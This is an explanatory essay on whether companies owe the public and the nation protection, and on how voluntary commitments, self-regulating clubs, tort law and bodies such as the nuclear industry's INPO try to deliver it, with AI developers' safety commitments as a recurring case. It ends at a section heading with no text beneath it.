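# Company duties to protect the public and the nation, and how voluntary commitments deliver them

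## What is asked of companies, and how a voluntary commitment is meant to work

National safety is the protection of a country's people and institutions from large-scale harm. It includes public safety, such as protection from a leaking chemical tank, and national security, such as protection from a foreign army or the theft of weapons technology. Governments employ soldiers, police and inspectors to provide this protection, but they do not own most of what needs protecting.

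The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reports that the private sector owns and operates most of the country's critical infrastructure. Critical infrastructure is the machinery, facilities and information systems that support government, public health and the economy, such as power lines, pipelines and water plants. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the risks to these private assets are often a shared public concern.

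American officials have long quoted a more exact figure, 85 percent, but nobody seems to know where it came from. Lawfare's *Is It Really 85 Percent?* found that the Federal Emergency Management Agency cited GAO, which cited the Department of Homeland Security, the emergency agency's own parent, and that the trail ended there without any data. Rosenzweig (2022), in *Turns Out It Is Not 85 Percent*, reported that three George Washington University students had since refuted the number. The evidence supports nothing more precise than "most."

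The private share is even larger in AI, where industry produced over 90% of notable models in 2025, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford University's HAI institute. The report also found that the most capable models are the least transparent, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basics such as training code and dataset size for several of their largest systems. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and a government needs the developer's help to find out what one can do before its release.

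### Five requests

Governments ask five things of companies in this position. The first and most basic is to avoid causing harm, as when a chemical manufacturer maintains its valves so that toxic gas does not drift into the next town. The second is to secure what they hold. For an AI developer, that means above all its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, because anyone who copies them has the model. The third is to test and disclose, as when a developer hires biologists to try to get weapons advice from a new model and publishes the results. The fourth is to warn of threats. A power company that finds an intruder in its network tells the authorities, who can alert other power companies. GAO counted 11 methods that 14 federal agencies use to share cyber threat information with infrastructure owners. The fifth is to assist the state, as when a satellite operator supplies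 an army with pictures of a battlefield.

These requests can conflict. A detailed public test report may help an attacker, and a company may believe that the help an army wants would cause harm.

Any of the five can be a moral duty, something a company ought to do, without being a legal duty, something a court or regulator can make it do. (People have long disagreed about whether companies owe the public such duties at all.) A voluntary commitment addresses duties that are moral but not legal. It is a public promise that no law requires a company to make and that the company can usually withdraw. In September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a safety accord that Trump called morally binding but that created no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

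Such promises often come with one of two kinds of arrangement. In a public-private one, a company and a government have a standing agreement to share access, information or tasks. Under self-regulation, an industry or a single company sets rules for itself and checks that it follows them.

### From duty to consequence

A duty has to go through four steps to change what a company does. Someone writes it down as a promise, the company turns the promise into working practice, someone checks the practice, and there are consequences if the company falls short. A scheme can fail at any of these steps.

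A written commitment can leave out the duty it is meant to deliver. In July 2023 seven AI companies gave the White House a set of promises on safety and security. They agreed to protect model weights and release them "only when intended", but Ee and O'Brien (2023), in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, pointed out that the text left out how a company would decide this. The companies also promised red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, but the text left out how the results would affect release. A company could therefore find an alarming weakness in testing, release the model anyway and still have kept its promise.

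A clear promise then needs a budget, staff and someone with the authority to stop a product. AI companies do part of this through safety frameworks, documents in which a company says which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Many rest on "if-then" commitments. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, give the example of a developer that finds a model able to help novices make biological or chemical weapons and must then add stronger security, limits on deployment and real-time monitoring. The usual failure inside the firm is what *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) calls proxy compliance, in which the company produces visible signs of safety, such as a published policy, because they cost less than real safety measures, such as a rebuilt security system. From outside, the two can look much the same.

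Checks are supposed to catch this, provided the checker is independent and has the necessary access. But AI developers have mostly checked themselves. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), the laboratories define what safety means in their voluntary commitments, judge whether they have met their own standards and interpret the results. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found no standardised external audits of the safety frameworks, and too little evidence to say how far companies were keeping their promises.

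If a checker finds a breach in a purely voluntary scheme, the penalties come from reputation, contracts and pressure from business partners, as *Beyond Training* (2026) describes them. They work if customers hear of the breach, care about it and have somewhere else to go. A company can also avoid a breach by rewriting the promise first, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* lists unilateral revision among the weaknesses of the AI commitments. This is why it matters to have a backstop, meaning a regulator, law, lawsuit or insurer that acts if the voluntary scheme fails. Legislators can also make the promised practice a legal requirement, which is called codification.

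Five questions bring out these weak points in any scheme, whether it covers reactors, pipelines or AI models:

1. What exactly did the company promise? Nobody can test a promise to "take security seriously". An inspector can test a promise to keep model weights off any machine with an internet connection.
2. Can an outsider check whether the company is keeping the promise?
3. Who does the checking: the company, its industry, an auditor it pays, or the state?
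4. What follows a breach?
5. Who can leave, and what does leaving cost them?

### Why a company would promise anything

Some of the reasons are commercial. A good reputation is worth money, and some customers, especially governments, buy only from suppliers that can show they follow recognised safety practices. An insurer may charge a careful firm less, or refuse to cover a careless one. Following an accepted practice helps a company defend itself against a negligence claim, but a public promise may help a court find it negligent, and may let the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, act if the company breaks that promise. Londono (2026) raises this point in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*.

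The motive that economists have studied most closely is the wish to avoid regulation. Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli published the standard model in 1998, with pollution as their subject. It has three players. A regulator offers a firm a voluntary agreement, and the firm accepts or refuses. If it refuses, the legislature may pass a mandatory rule, with probability p. The firm does not know whether the rule will come, so it weighs the cost of the agreement against the cost it can expect from refusing. It accepts if

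V ≤ p × M

where V is what the voluntary scheme would cost the firm and M is what the mandatory rule would cost.

Suppose a law would cost a firm $50 million and has a 40% chance of passing. Refusing a voluntary scheme then has an expected cost of $20 million, so the firm will accept any scheme that costs up to that amount. If the chance of a law drops to 10%, the most it will accept is $5 million, even though the hazard and the firm's ability to pay have not changed.

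The regulator makes a similar calculation. It will accept a scheme weaker than the ideal law because the ideal law may never pass. An exercise in SRCC's *Voluntary Environmental Actions*, teaching notes from a Delhi college based on Charles Kolstad's economics textbook, illustrates both calculations with numbers. Removing *a* units of pollution is worth 100*a* − *a*²/2 to society. Each unit costs the firm 20 under a law and 10 under a voluntary agreement, where it can choose its own methods. The best law would require the firm to remove 80 units, the point where the benefit of one more unit (100 − *a*) equals its cost of 20. This would cost the firm 1,600 and leave society 3,200 better off.

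Suppose that law has a 50% chance of passing. The firm's expected cost from refusing is 800, the cost of cutting 80 units voluntarily, so it will agree to any cut up to that size. The regulator's expected gain from waiting is 1,600, which a voluntary cut of 20 units would match. (The notes give different answers, 10 and 40, which do not follow from their own formulas.) A deal can therefore be anywhere from 20 to 80 units. If the law has a 10% chance, the range falls to about 4 to 16 units. The ideal voluntary cut is 90 units, which the firm would accept only if the law had at least a 56% chance.

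The general results match the exercise. A companion paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997), showed that with a single firm some mutually beneficial agreement always exists, and that the agreement is generally stronger when a law is more likely. The ideal level becomes possible, though not certain, once the threat is large enough. A signed agreement is therefore weak evidence of a strong scheme, since a firm facing almost no threat will also sign something. *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson, 2018), a review of the later literature, cites several scholars who think voluntary approaches work best when backed by a strong regulatory threat.

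The model makes two assumptions that are generous to voluntary schemes. It treats p as fixed, although companies lobby to lower it or to weaken the law, and it assumes that a firm that signs will comply. Glachant (2004) dropped both assumptions in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, noting that almost no real agreements were legally binding, except a few in the Netherlands and Belgium. If a firm breaks its word, the regulator can punish it only by going back to ask for the law, which takes time. So the firm compares the cost of keeping its promise today with the cost of a law some years off.

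With $5 million in lobbying added to the $50 million rule, the punishment totals $55 million. If the firm values a dollar that far in the future at 30 cents today, the punishment is equivalent to $16.5 million now, so the firm will break a promise that costs $20 million to keep. It may have signed only to delay the law. In Glachant's model, a voluntary agreement never reaches the socially ideal level, but it can still be better than the law a heavily lobbied legislature would pass. Where legislators resist lobbying, the agreement is better than the law only if the firm cares enough about the future for the punishment to deter it.

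### Free-riders and clubs

One firm facing one regulator is the easy case. When a threat hangs over a whole industry, each firm would like the others to do the work that keeps the law away. Economists call this free-riding. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, illustrate it with two identical firms that each emit 10 units of pollution and earn $100. The regulator wants total emissions down from 20 to 16 and will impose a tax of $4 a unit if the firms do not get there themselves. If both join, each cuts 2 units. If only one joins, it has to cut all 4. Their profits come out as follows:

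| | Firm B joins | Firm B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A joins** | A $96, B $96 | A $84, B $100 |
| **Firm A stays out** | A $100, B $84 | A $64, B $64 |

If B joins, A does better by staying out ($100 against $96). If B stays out, A does better by joining alone ($84 against $64), because the tax would reduce its earnings more than the extra cuts would. The industry still meets the target, but at a higher total cost than under the tax, because one firm makes all the cuts instead of sharing them. When Dawson and Segerson tighten the target to 12 units, a lone volunteer earns $36, exactly what it would earn under the tax. Nobody joining then also becomes a stable outcome, so more demanding schemes can fail more easily.

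The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash (2013) argue in *Green Clubs* that a firm that joins a voluntary scheme gets a benefit that outsiders cannot have. They compare such schemes to a golf club or a toll bridge, where only those who pay have access and one person's use does not spoil another's. The benefit members share is the scheme's good name. Customers, lenders and regulators would often like to favour responsible firms but cannot tell which they are, and they can identify them by their membership. Free-riders save the money they would have spent on joining, but they cannot use the scheme's name to attract this favour.

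The label is worth having only if members deserve it, so a club needs what Potoski and Prakash call swords: outside audits, disclosure of results, and sanctions for members who shirk. The club also has to decide how strict to be, since tougher standards make the label more valuable but drive away firms for which the reward is too small. Outsiders also have reason to distrust a club, because it can earn a reputation for strictness and then quietly relax its rules. Potoski and Prakash expect them to be especially suspicious of clubs that an industry association runs.

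The best evidence that clubs can work comes from ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that 250,000 facilities in 155 countries had adopted by 2010. Prakash and Potoski report in their book on the programme that its members, on average, pollute less and comply better with government regulation. But ISO 14001 is an unusually favourable case, because its brand is well known and many business customers ask for it.

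A voluntary club is less suited to protecting national safety, because the people a disaster would hurt are often not the company's customers and so cannot pressure it by withholding purchases. SRCC's notes warn that the firms most likely to join are those already performing best, and a single careless firm outside the club can still cause the disaster. Recruiting every firm would solve that problem, but customers could then no longer use the club's label to choose between firms. In AI, some outsiders cannot be recruited, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately. *Beyond Training* concludes that self-regulation among the big commercial providers cannot reach that use at all.

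## Do companies owe the public or the nation protection?

Clubs and regulatory threats work by giving companies an incentive to protect the public or the nation. A duty, if companies have one, would bind them even without that incentive, so it matters most where clubs and threats fail to provide it. Luigi Zingales, in *Friedman's Principle, 50 years Later*, traces the argument over such a duty to the early 1930s, when the legal scholars Adolf Berle and E. Merrick Dodd debated in the *Harvard Law Review* whether corporations exist for their shareholders alone or for a wider group.

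### Managers work for the shareholders

The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known statement of the shareholder side in *A Friedman doctrine* (1970). He argued that a corporate executive is an employee of the company's owners and should run the business as they wish, which usually means making as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. If an executive spends more on cutting pollution than the law requires or the company's interest justifies, the money comes from shareholders through lower returns, customers through higher prices or workers through lower wages. In Friedman's view, the executive has in effect taxed them and decided how to spend the proceeds, and voters had no say in either decision. He also doubted that executives would spend the money well, since running a company does not teach them how to solve problems such as inflation.

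On this view, protecting the country is the state's job. The state can tax people to pay for an army, and it can pass laws about chemical tanks. The company's role is to pay its taxes and obey the laws.

Friedman's position leaves more room for safety than its reputation suggests. Elrick and Thies note that the famous wording, that the social responsibility of business is to increase its profits, appears only once in his writings, as a headline. His full sentence requires a company to stay "within the rules of the game", without deception or fraud. He did not object to sole owners spending their own money on good causes, or to investors setting up a company for a purpose other than profit. He also accepted spending that helps the company in the long run, such as a power company strengthening its network because an outage would ruin it, though he disliked hearing such spending described as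 social responsibility.

Friedman's argument runs into trouble with people who have no dealings with the company. In his ideal market, nobody coerces anybody and everyone involved has agreed to take part, but a family living downwind of a chemical plant never agreed. If the plant's managers leave a worn valve in place because no inspector requires a new one, they impose a burden on that family without giving it a say, which is what Friedman accuses the socially responsible executive of doing to shareholders.

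Friedman's answer is that the family should ask for a law. He argued that people who complain that politics is too slow for urgent problems have failed to persuade a majority and want to get their way undemocratically. This is a good reply to an executive who wants to fight inflation with company money, but a poor one when the majority has never considered a hazard because only the company knows about it, as can easily happen with a new AI model. Friedman's ban on deception would bar the company from lying about the hazard but would not clearly require the company to disclose it.

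### States protect, companies respect

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* give states and companies different responsibilities. John Ruggie, the UN Secretary-General's special representative, spent six years on them, and the Human Rights Council endorsed them in June 2011. States "must protect" people against human rights abuses by others, including companies, through laws, inspections and courts. Companies "should respect" human rights by not infringing them and by dealing with any harm they are involved in.

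A company's responsibility to respect human rights covers harm it causes, harm it contributes to, and harm linked to its products or services through a business partner. To meet this responsibility, a company looks for ways its work could hurt people, acts on what it finds, tracks whether the action worked and tells outsiders about it. A company whose work carries severe risks should report formally. The rights include those in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, such as the right to life, so the responsibility would clearly cover a toxic leak or an engineered epidemic.

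Under the UN's scheme, a company's responsibility goes beyond obeying national law, which contradicts Friedman. That responsibility remains even if the state is unable or unwilling to do its own part, so an AI developer in a country with no AI law would still have it.

The Principles create no new obligations in international law, and their commentary separates the responsibility to respect human rights from legal liability, so critics can fairly ask what happens to a company that ignores the Principles. The UN answers that states should combine voluntary and mandatory measures and turn the standard into law where necessary. France did this in 2017, when it required its largest companies to publish and carry out plans for preventing serious harm to people and the environment.

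The gap is bigger for national safety. "Respect" applies to harm in which a company is somehow involved, but much of what governments want concerns harm that a company could only help prevent. A satellite operator that notices an army gathering on a border does not infringe anybody's rights by keeping quiet. The Principles mostly give companies reasons to be cautious about helping with defence. Companies in armed conflicts should respect the laws of war, and a company that knowingly gives substantial practical help to a crime may be an accomplice to it.

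### Whoever creates a risk must control it

English judges stated this idea in the 1860s in *Rylands v Fletcher*. A mill owner had a reservoir built, and its water broke through old shafts and flooded a neighbour's mine. The owner had not personally been careless, but Justice Blackburn held him liable because a person who collects something likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril".

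The moral argument behind the rule is fairness. Two drivers on the same road put each other at roughly equal risk, but the reservoir owner puts the miner at a risk the miner does not return, and keeps the profits from the mill. A business can also spread the cost of an accident across the customers who benefit from its work, instead of leaving it all with whoever was nearby.

Model weights are a little like the water in that reservoir. They may do no harm on the developer's servers but a great deal of harm if a criminal group copies them. The principle therefore gives developers a reason to guard their weights even if theft wouldn't reduce their sales.

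A company's duty to protect the public is harder to justify when somebody else does the damage. If a gang uses an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, the gang is to blame, and few people would hold a hardware shop responsible for a burglary committed with a crowbar it sold. Every useful product creates some risk, so holding sellers responsible for all of it would stop most trade.

Defenders of the principle can reply that AI models can differ from crowbars, which burglars can get anywhere and the shop cannot take back. An AI company may know from its own tests that a model gives attackers help they could not easily find elsewhere. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can also refuse requests and cut off users. Once it publishes the weights, it loses that control, so it is responsible mainly for the decision to publish.

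### Whoever can prevent harm most cheaply should do so

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar and later a judge, set out a principle that doesn't depend on who created the risk. The Federalist Society's *Best Cost Avoider* summarises it as the idea that, in some situations, whoever can prevent or remedy a problem most cheaply should pay to do it. Jules Coleman's *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents* (2005) explains that the aim is to minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them.

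Suppose a plant's gas leaks cost a town an average of $10 million a year. The plant could stop them for $2 million a year, the state could do it with constant inspections for $4 million, and residents could protect themselves with sealed rooms for $6 million. The plant should act, because that cuts the total cost the most, from $10 million to $2 million. If the state could stop the leaks for $1 million, it should act instead, even though the gas is the plant's. If nobody could prevent the harm for less than $10 million, Calabresi's approach would be to let the leaks happen and consider how to share the losses.

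Applied to national safety, the rule can place a duty on companies that have done nothing wrong. If a laboratory that makes DNA to order could stop a would-be poisoner by checking customers' orders, and could do so more cheaply than an AI developer could, the rule would place that duty on the laboratory.

Coleman calls Calabresi's book the most important work on tort theory, the theory of civil wrongs, in fifty years, but thinks its influence has done more harm than good. He objects that it turns wrongs into costs. Calabresi could have started from harms, wrongdoing or the invasion of rights, and each would have led to a different account of what the law is for. Suppose a company knows a storage tank is corroding but leaves it unrepaired because it correctly calculates that compensating the neighbours would cost less. The cost calculation gives no grounds for condemning the company, yet most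 people would say it had wronged the neighbours.

Calabresi did require accident law to be fair as well as to reduce costs, but Coleman complains that he never made clear whether fairness limits the search for savings or is just one more thing to weigh. Calabresi's later article with Melamed, *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), offers a partial answer. It distinguishes a rule that lets someone damage an interest and pay for it afterwards from a rule that requires the holder's consent beforehand. Paying afterwards makes sense for a dented car, but not for a town that might not be there to receive the payment.

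Nobody has the numbers required to apply the rule, either. Suppose an AI failure would cost $1 trillion. If the chance of it is 1 in 1,000 a year, society should be willing to spend up to $1 billion a year to prevent it. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the figure is $10 million. Experts could easily disagree by a factor of 100 about the risk from a new kind of model, and a company estimating the risk of its own product has an interest in the lower figure.

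### Firms that benefit from a nation owe it help

Alexander Karp and Nicholas Zamiska write in *The Technological Republic* (2025) that Silicon Valley's "engineering elite" has an "affirmative obligation" to take part in defending the nation. Karp is the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to defence and intelligence agencies, and Zamiska is its head of corporate affairs.

Karp and Zamiska's case is partly historical. The federal government began supporting a wide range of research in the 1940s. Fairchild, whose semiconductor division helped make the first personal computers possible, built reconnaissance equipment for CIA satellites from the late 1950s. For a time, Santa Clara County produced all of the US Navy's ballistic missiles. Karp and Zamiska add that the industry could never have grown as it did without the protection of individual rights that took its modern shape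 in the West. They complain that later founders used this inheritance to build shopping sites and photo-sharing apps. In April 2026 Palantir posted a 22-point version of the argument on X, saying that Silicon Valley owes the country a "moral debt". Fortune (2026) reported that the post had drawn 32 million views.

Forever Wars' *The Tech Oligarch's Republic* takes a hostile view, reading the talk of debt as a claim that Silicon Valley must make weapons for the Pentagon. Palantir would profit if more people believed in this duty, which is a reason to examine the argument closely but does not refute it.

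A more basic objection is that receiving a benefit does not settle how to repay it. Companies and their employees already pay taxes, which the government can spend on weapons. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that people cannot put others in their debt simply by giving them things they never asked for. Defenders of the debt can answer that the early companies did ask, since they competed for government contracts. But this answer supports a much weaker claim against an engineer born in 1995 who works for a company founded in 2021 than against Fairchild and Lockheed.

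A better argument for Karp and Zamiska is that the country needs the help. They describe a state that has retreated from large technical projects and left them to the private sector, so if the engineers stay away, nobody else can do the work. This argument is close to Calabresi's reasoning and does not depend on anyone's history. But it does not settle what the help should be. A person can accept that engineers should help defend the country and still think that a particular war or surveillance programme endangers it.

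Friedman accepted that an executive might well feel a responsibility to their country, and gave the example of leaving a job to join the armed forces. The executive would then be spending their own time instead of the shareholders' money.

### Who decides what safety requires?

A company that accepts a duty to protect the public must decide which dangers matter, how much risk is acceptable and whose interests give way, though nobody elected it to do so. Friedman made an early form of this objection. He wrote that an executive who acts for the public becomes "legislator, executive and jurist", and that people who do a civil servant's work should be chosen through a political process. Karp and Zamiska take nearly the opposite view, urging people in the private sector not to leave questions of national purpose to others, even if they feel they lack the authority to address them.

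OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) argues that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules and safeguards for AI, and that no one laboratory or company should decide how fast AI develops. OpenAI wants Congress to require safety frameworks, annual independent audits, reports of serious incidents, protection for whistleblowers and security for unreleased model weights, with enforceable penalties. Developers would also have to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body for AI, test the most capable models before release.

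But CAISI would not be able to stop a release. It could recommend changes, and the developer would publish the findings, explain its response and make the final decision. If CAISI missed its deadline because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI favours this arrangement because it wants to keep releasing models in frequent steps, and it warns against giving a new institution more than it can handle. Elected officials would therefore decide what developers must test and report, but the developer would still decide whether a particular model was safe enough to release, which is the decision the legitimacy objection is mostly about.

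The timing of OpenAI's proposal invites suspicion too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* notes that the proposal came a day after a White House executive order on AI and in the week that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. The order made testing voluntary and ruled out mandatory approval, so OpenAI was asking for stricter rules than the government wanted. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* says OpenAI was probably motivated by both real concern and self-interest, since compulsory reviews favour large, well-funded companies and could keep cheaper Chinese models out of the American market.

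The legitimacy objection also has a weakness, because a company cannot avoid making decisions about national safety. Releasing a model without testing it for weapons knowledge is such a decision, and a less informed one than if the company had run the tests. Until a legislature acts, the public may have no protection except the judgement of unelected people.

The objection also does not apply equally to everything governments ask for. A company that repairs a valve or secures its model weights is limiting its own power to hurt people, and it needs no mandate for that. The objection is stronger when a company reports customers to the police, because the company then decides what counts as suspicious and who loses their privacy. It is stronger still when a company chooses which military operations to support. Even so, the objection does not clearly favour obeying the current government, whose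 orders may lack legal authority.

### Companies that declined the job

Governments can also pass responsibility to companies that do not want it. Madeline Carr's *Public–private partnerships in national cyber-security strategies* (2016) examines how Britain and the United States did this with the computer networks that run power, water and transport. Carr compared the two governments' strategies with congressional testimony and audits, and interviewed officials, infrastructure operators and security firms over 18 months.

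American presidents from Bill Clinton onward called partnership with the private sector the "cornerstone" of cyber security, but none explicitly defined the partnership. The 2003 US strategy held that the federal government could not and should not secure the networks of private banks and energy companies. Companies were willing to secure their own systems as long as an outage would cost them more than preventing it. Beyond that, they objected to the expense and to the lawsuits that might follow if they accepted liability for national security. A witness told Congress that industry expected the government to deal with organised crime, terrorists and hostile states.

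To illustrate the gap with invented numbers, suppose a power cut would cost a region $200 million, including $10 million for the power company, and there is a 5% chance of one each year. The company has reason to spend up to $500,000 a year on prevention, while the region as a whole has reason to spend up to $10 million. Nobody has agreed to pay the other $9.5 million, even though neither the company nor the government has miscalculated.

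In a 2010 audit that Carr cites, GAO found that four of the five industries it studied largely met the government's expectation that they would carry out agreed plans and good practice. But the information technology industry, on which the others depended, showed little or no commitment to doing so, and it met expectations well on only one of ten criteria, technical expertise.

Carr's interviews were informal and anonymous, and she uses them only to support the documents. *Public–private partnerships on cyber security*, an article in the same journal, takes a more favorable view of such partnerships. It argues that loyalty and commitment also hold them together, and that partners can work well without agreeing on the threat. Carr's own interviews give this some support, since people in industry said they shared information most readily with colleagues they knew and trusted. But that kind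 of trust helps more with passing on warnings than with rebuilding networks. Carr concludes that a partnership needs either shared interests or rules, and that this one had too little of both.

### What the law requires

Common law, the judge-made law of England, the United States and many other countries, imposes no general duty to rescue, so a strong swimmer may legally watch a stranger drown. France and Germany make it a crime to withhold easy help in an emergency, and a few American states have mild versions of the rule, such as Vermont's, which carries a fine of up to $100.

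Several exceptions in the common law matter for companies. A special relationship can create a duty, such as the relationship between a hotel and its guests or an employer and its workers. Courts have sometimes extended this duty to protect people outside the relationship, most famously in California's Tarasoff ruling on therapists whose patients threaten other people. Someone who has created a danger must also take reasonable care to prevent further harm from it.

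If a company undertakes to protect people, and they rely on it or its carelessness increases their risk, a court may hold it to a duty it would not otherwise have had. A voluntary commitment could conceivably create such a duty, but the case would be difficult to win because few members of the public could show that they relied on a promise made at the White House. Still, the possibility gives company lawyers a reason to keep such promises vague.

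Negligence is the main rule for harm that a company does cause. An injured person must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused their injury. In 1947, Judge Learned Hand suggested a test, similar to Calabresi's calculation, that a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm multiplied by its probability. If a $2 million repair would remove a 10% chance of a $50 million leak, the expected loss is $5 million, so the company should make the repair. A company may still be liable when a criminal did the final damage, particularly if the crime was foreseeable and the company's own carelessness made it possible.

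Product liability covers things a company sells. A manufacturer can be liable if an item leaves the factory faulty, if its design is unreasonably dangerous or if its warnings are inadequate. Whether software counts as a product has long been uncertain in American law. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of a 14-year-old user to proceed where they concerned the app's design, not the ideas it expressed. A 2024 European Union directive treats software, including AI, as a product and gives member states until 9 December 2026 to write this into national law.

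Legal scholars disagree about how far these rules will reach AI developers. In a 2024 report for the research organisation RAND on American tort liability for large-scale AI damage, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey concluded that developers already face substantial legal risk, and that those who fall behind the industry's leading safety practices face more. If so, voluntary standards can acquire legal force without a new statute.

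Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argued the same year that ordinary negligence law would not be enough. Courts usually ask whether the company neglected a specific precaution, and they may never ask whether it should have built the system at all. Weil proposed that courts treat training and releasing advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting, so that a company would be liable for harm even if it took care, much as under the reservoir rule. He also wanted courts to award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been catastrophes, since no court could collect damages after the catastrophe itself.

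Lawsuits have other limits in protecting the nation. Most American courts reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, which many cyberattack victims suffer. Victims may be unable to prove which model an attacker used. A company can pay only what it owns and what its insurers cover, so any damage beyond that amount costs it nothing more.

The law on directors' duties is closer to Friedman's account. In Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, directors owe their duties to the corporation and its shareholders. Judges give them wide freedom to spend money on safety if they can connect it to the company's interests. Directors must also try in good faith to oversee the company's most serious risks. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let a suit proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because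 the board appeared to have no system for monitoring food safety. A shareholder brought the suit on the company's behalf, and this kind of suit was not available to the families of the dead.

Delaware also offers a legal form called the public benefit corporation, which both Anthropic and OpenAI have adopted for their businesses. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. This allows directors to put safety ahead of profit, but the public cannot sue to make them do so. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they generally need to hold at least 2% of the shares.

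The five things governments ask of companies therefore have very different standing:

| Duty | Moral standing | US law | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid causing harm | Widely accepted | Law: negligence and product liability, with stricter rules for abnormally dangerous activities | Whether software is a product; who answers for a criminal's misuse |
| Secure what they hold | Widely accepted where theft or escape would endanger others | Partly law: negligence and rules for particular industries; for model weights, mainly recent state AI laws | How much protection against a hostile state a company should pay for |
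| Test and disclose | Testing widely accepted; publishing the results less so | Partly law: product warnings and recent state AI laws | How much to publish; who decides on release |
| Warn of threats | Widely accepted when the danger is clear and a warning is cheap | No general duty; exceptions for special relationships and some regulated industries | How certain a company must be before it gives up a customer's privacy |
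| Assist the state | Disputed | No general duty, though the government can compel some help | Whether any debt exists, what would repay it and who may refuse |

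## Industries that inspected themselves: nuclear power and chemicals

American law mostly deals with a company's carelessness after it has hurt somebody. After disasters at a nuclear power station and a pesticide plant, the nuclear and chemical industries promised to hold their members to a higher standard than the law did. The nuclear industry sent inspectors into every plant, and its scheme has a good reputation. The chemical industry let its members grade themselves, and researchers who later compared members' pollution with that of other companies found no sign that the promise had reduced it.

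### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, operators misread their instruments and made matters worse, and part of the reactor core melted. A valve had stuck in much the same way at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, but nobody had passed a clear warning to other plants.

President Carter appointed a commission, which concluded that obeying the government's rules was not enough. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) recounts that the commission wanted the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

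INPO's main work is visiting plants. A team that includes engineers on loan from other utilities spends about two weeks observing a plant and compares what it sees with INPO's objectives. These are broader and more demanding than the regulations of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. INPO tells a plant what to achieve and lets it choose how. At the time of GAO's review, INPO was visiting each plant about every 17 months.

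INPO also spreads news of mishaps, which nobody did in 1977. In June 1989 a maintenance crew at the Brunswick plant in North Carolina put a cable in the wrong place. Two pumps stopped and the company had to shut the reactor down. By late September INPO had sent other operators an account of the incident.

After a visit, INPO rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5, and the public never sees the rating. Once a year the utilities' chief executives meet privately, and INPO shows them how each plant scored. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) draws on well over a hundred interviews to describe how bad safety practice was before 1979 and how INPO changed it, largely through this kind of peer pressure. The title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could finish the whole industry, which gave each chief executive a selfish reason to care about the worst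 plant.

Utilities face financial pressure as well as embarrassment. INPO gives its reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer that the utilities set up to cover plant damage and the cost of buying replacement electricity. A plant with a poor rating can pay a higher premium, and NEIL expects its customers to be INPO members, so leaving INPO would be expensive. The Price-Anderson Act also makes utilities pay for one another's accidents. If an accident does more harm to the public than the plant's own liability insurance covers, every reactor owner in the country has to contribute, up to a limit that now exceeds $150 million a reactor.

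Executives of the companies INPO grades also govern it. NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes a board of 12 utility chief executives and two company presidents. Outsiders would normally distrust such an arrangement, and INPO has no legal power. But the NRC can fine an operator or close a plant, and it keeps its own inspectors at every site. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

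### Peach Bottom

The best-known test of the arrangement came at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised the plant for years and pressed executives at its owner, Philadelphia Electric, to fix the problems, with little result. In March 1987 the NRC received a report that operators were sleeping in the control room, and on 31 March it ordered the company to shut down both reactors.

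INPO then became much more forceful. It judged the company's recovery plans inadequate, blamed senior management and complained to the board of directors. The company's chairman and president both left in 1988, and the NRC let the plant restart in 1989.

The Peach Bottom case can support either view of self-regulation. Peer pressure failed for years because management was willing to put up with it. Once the reactors were closed and the company was losing money every day, the same criticism from INPO helped remove the company's top executives. An agency that knew only the rules might have settled for new operators and a new shift schedule. INPO knew how a good plant was managed, but the company didn't listen until the NRC ordered the shutdown.

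### What the secrecy costs

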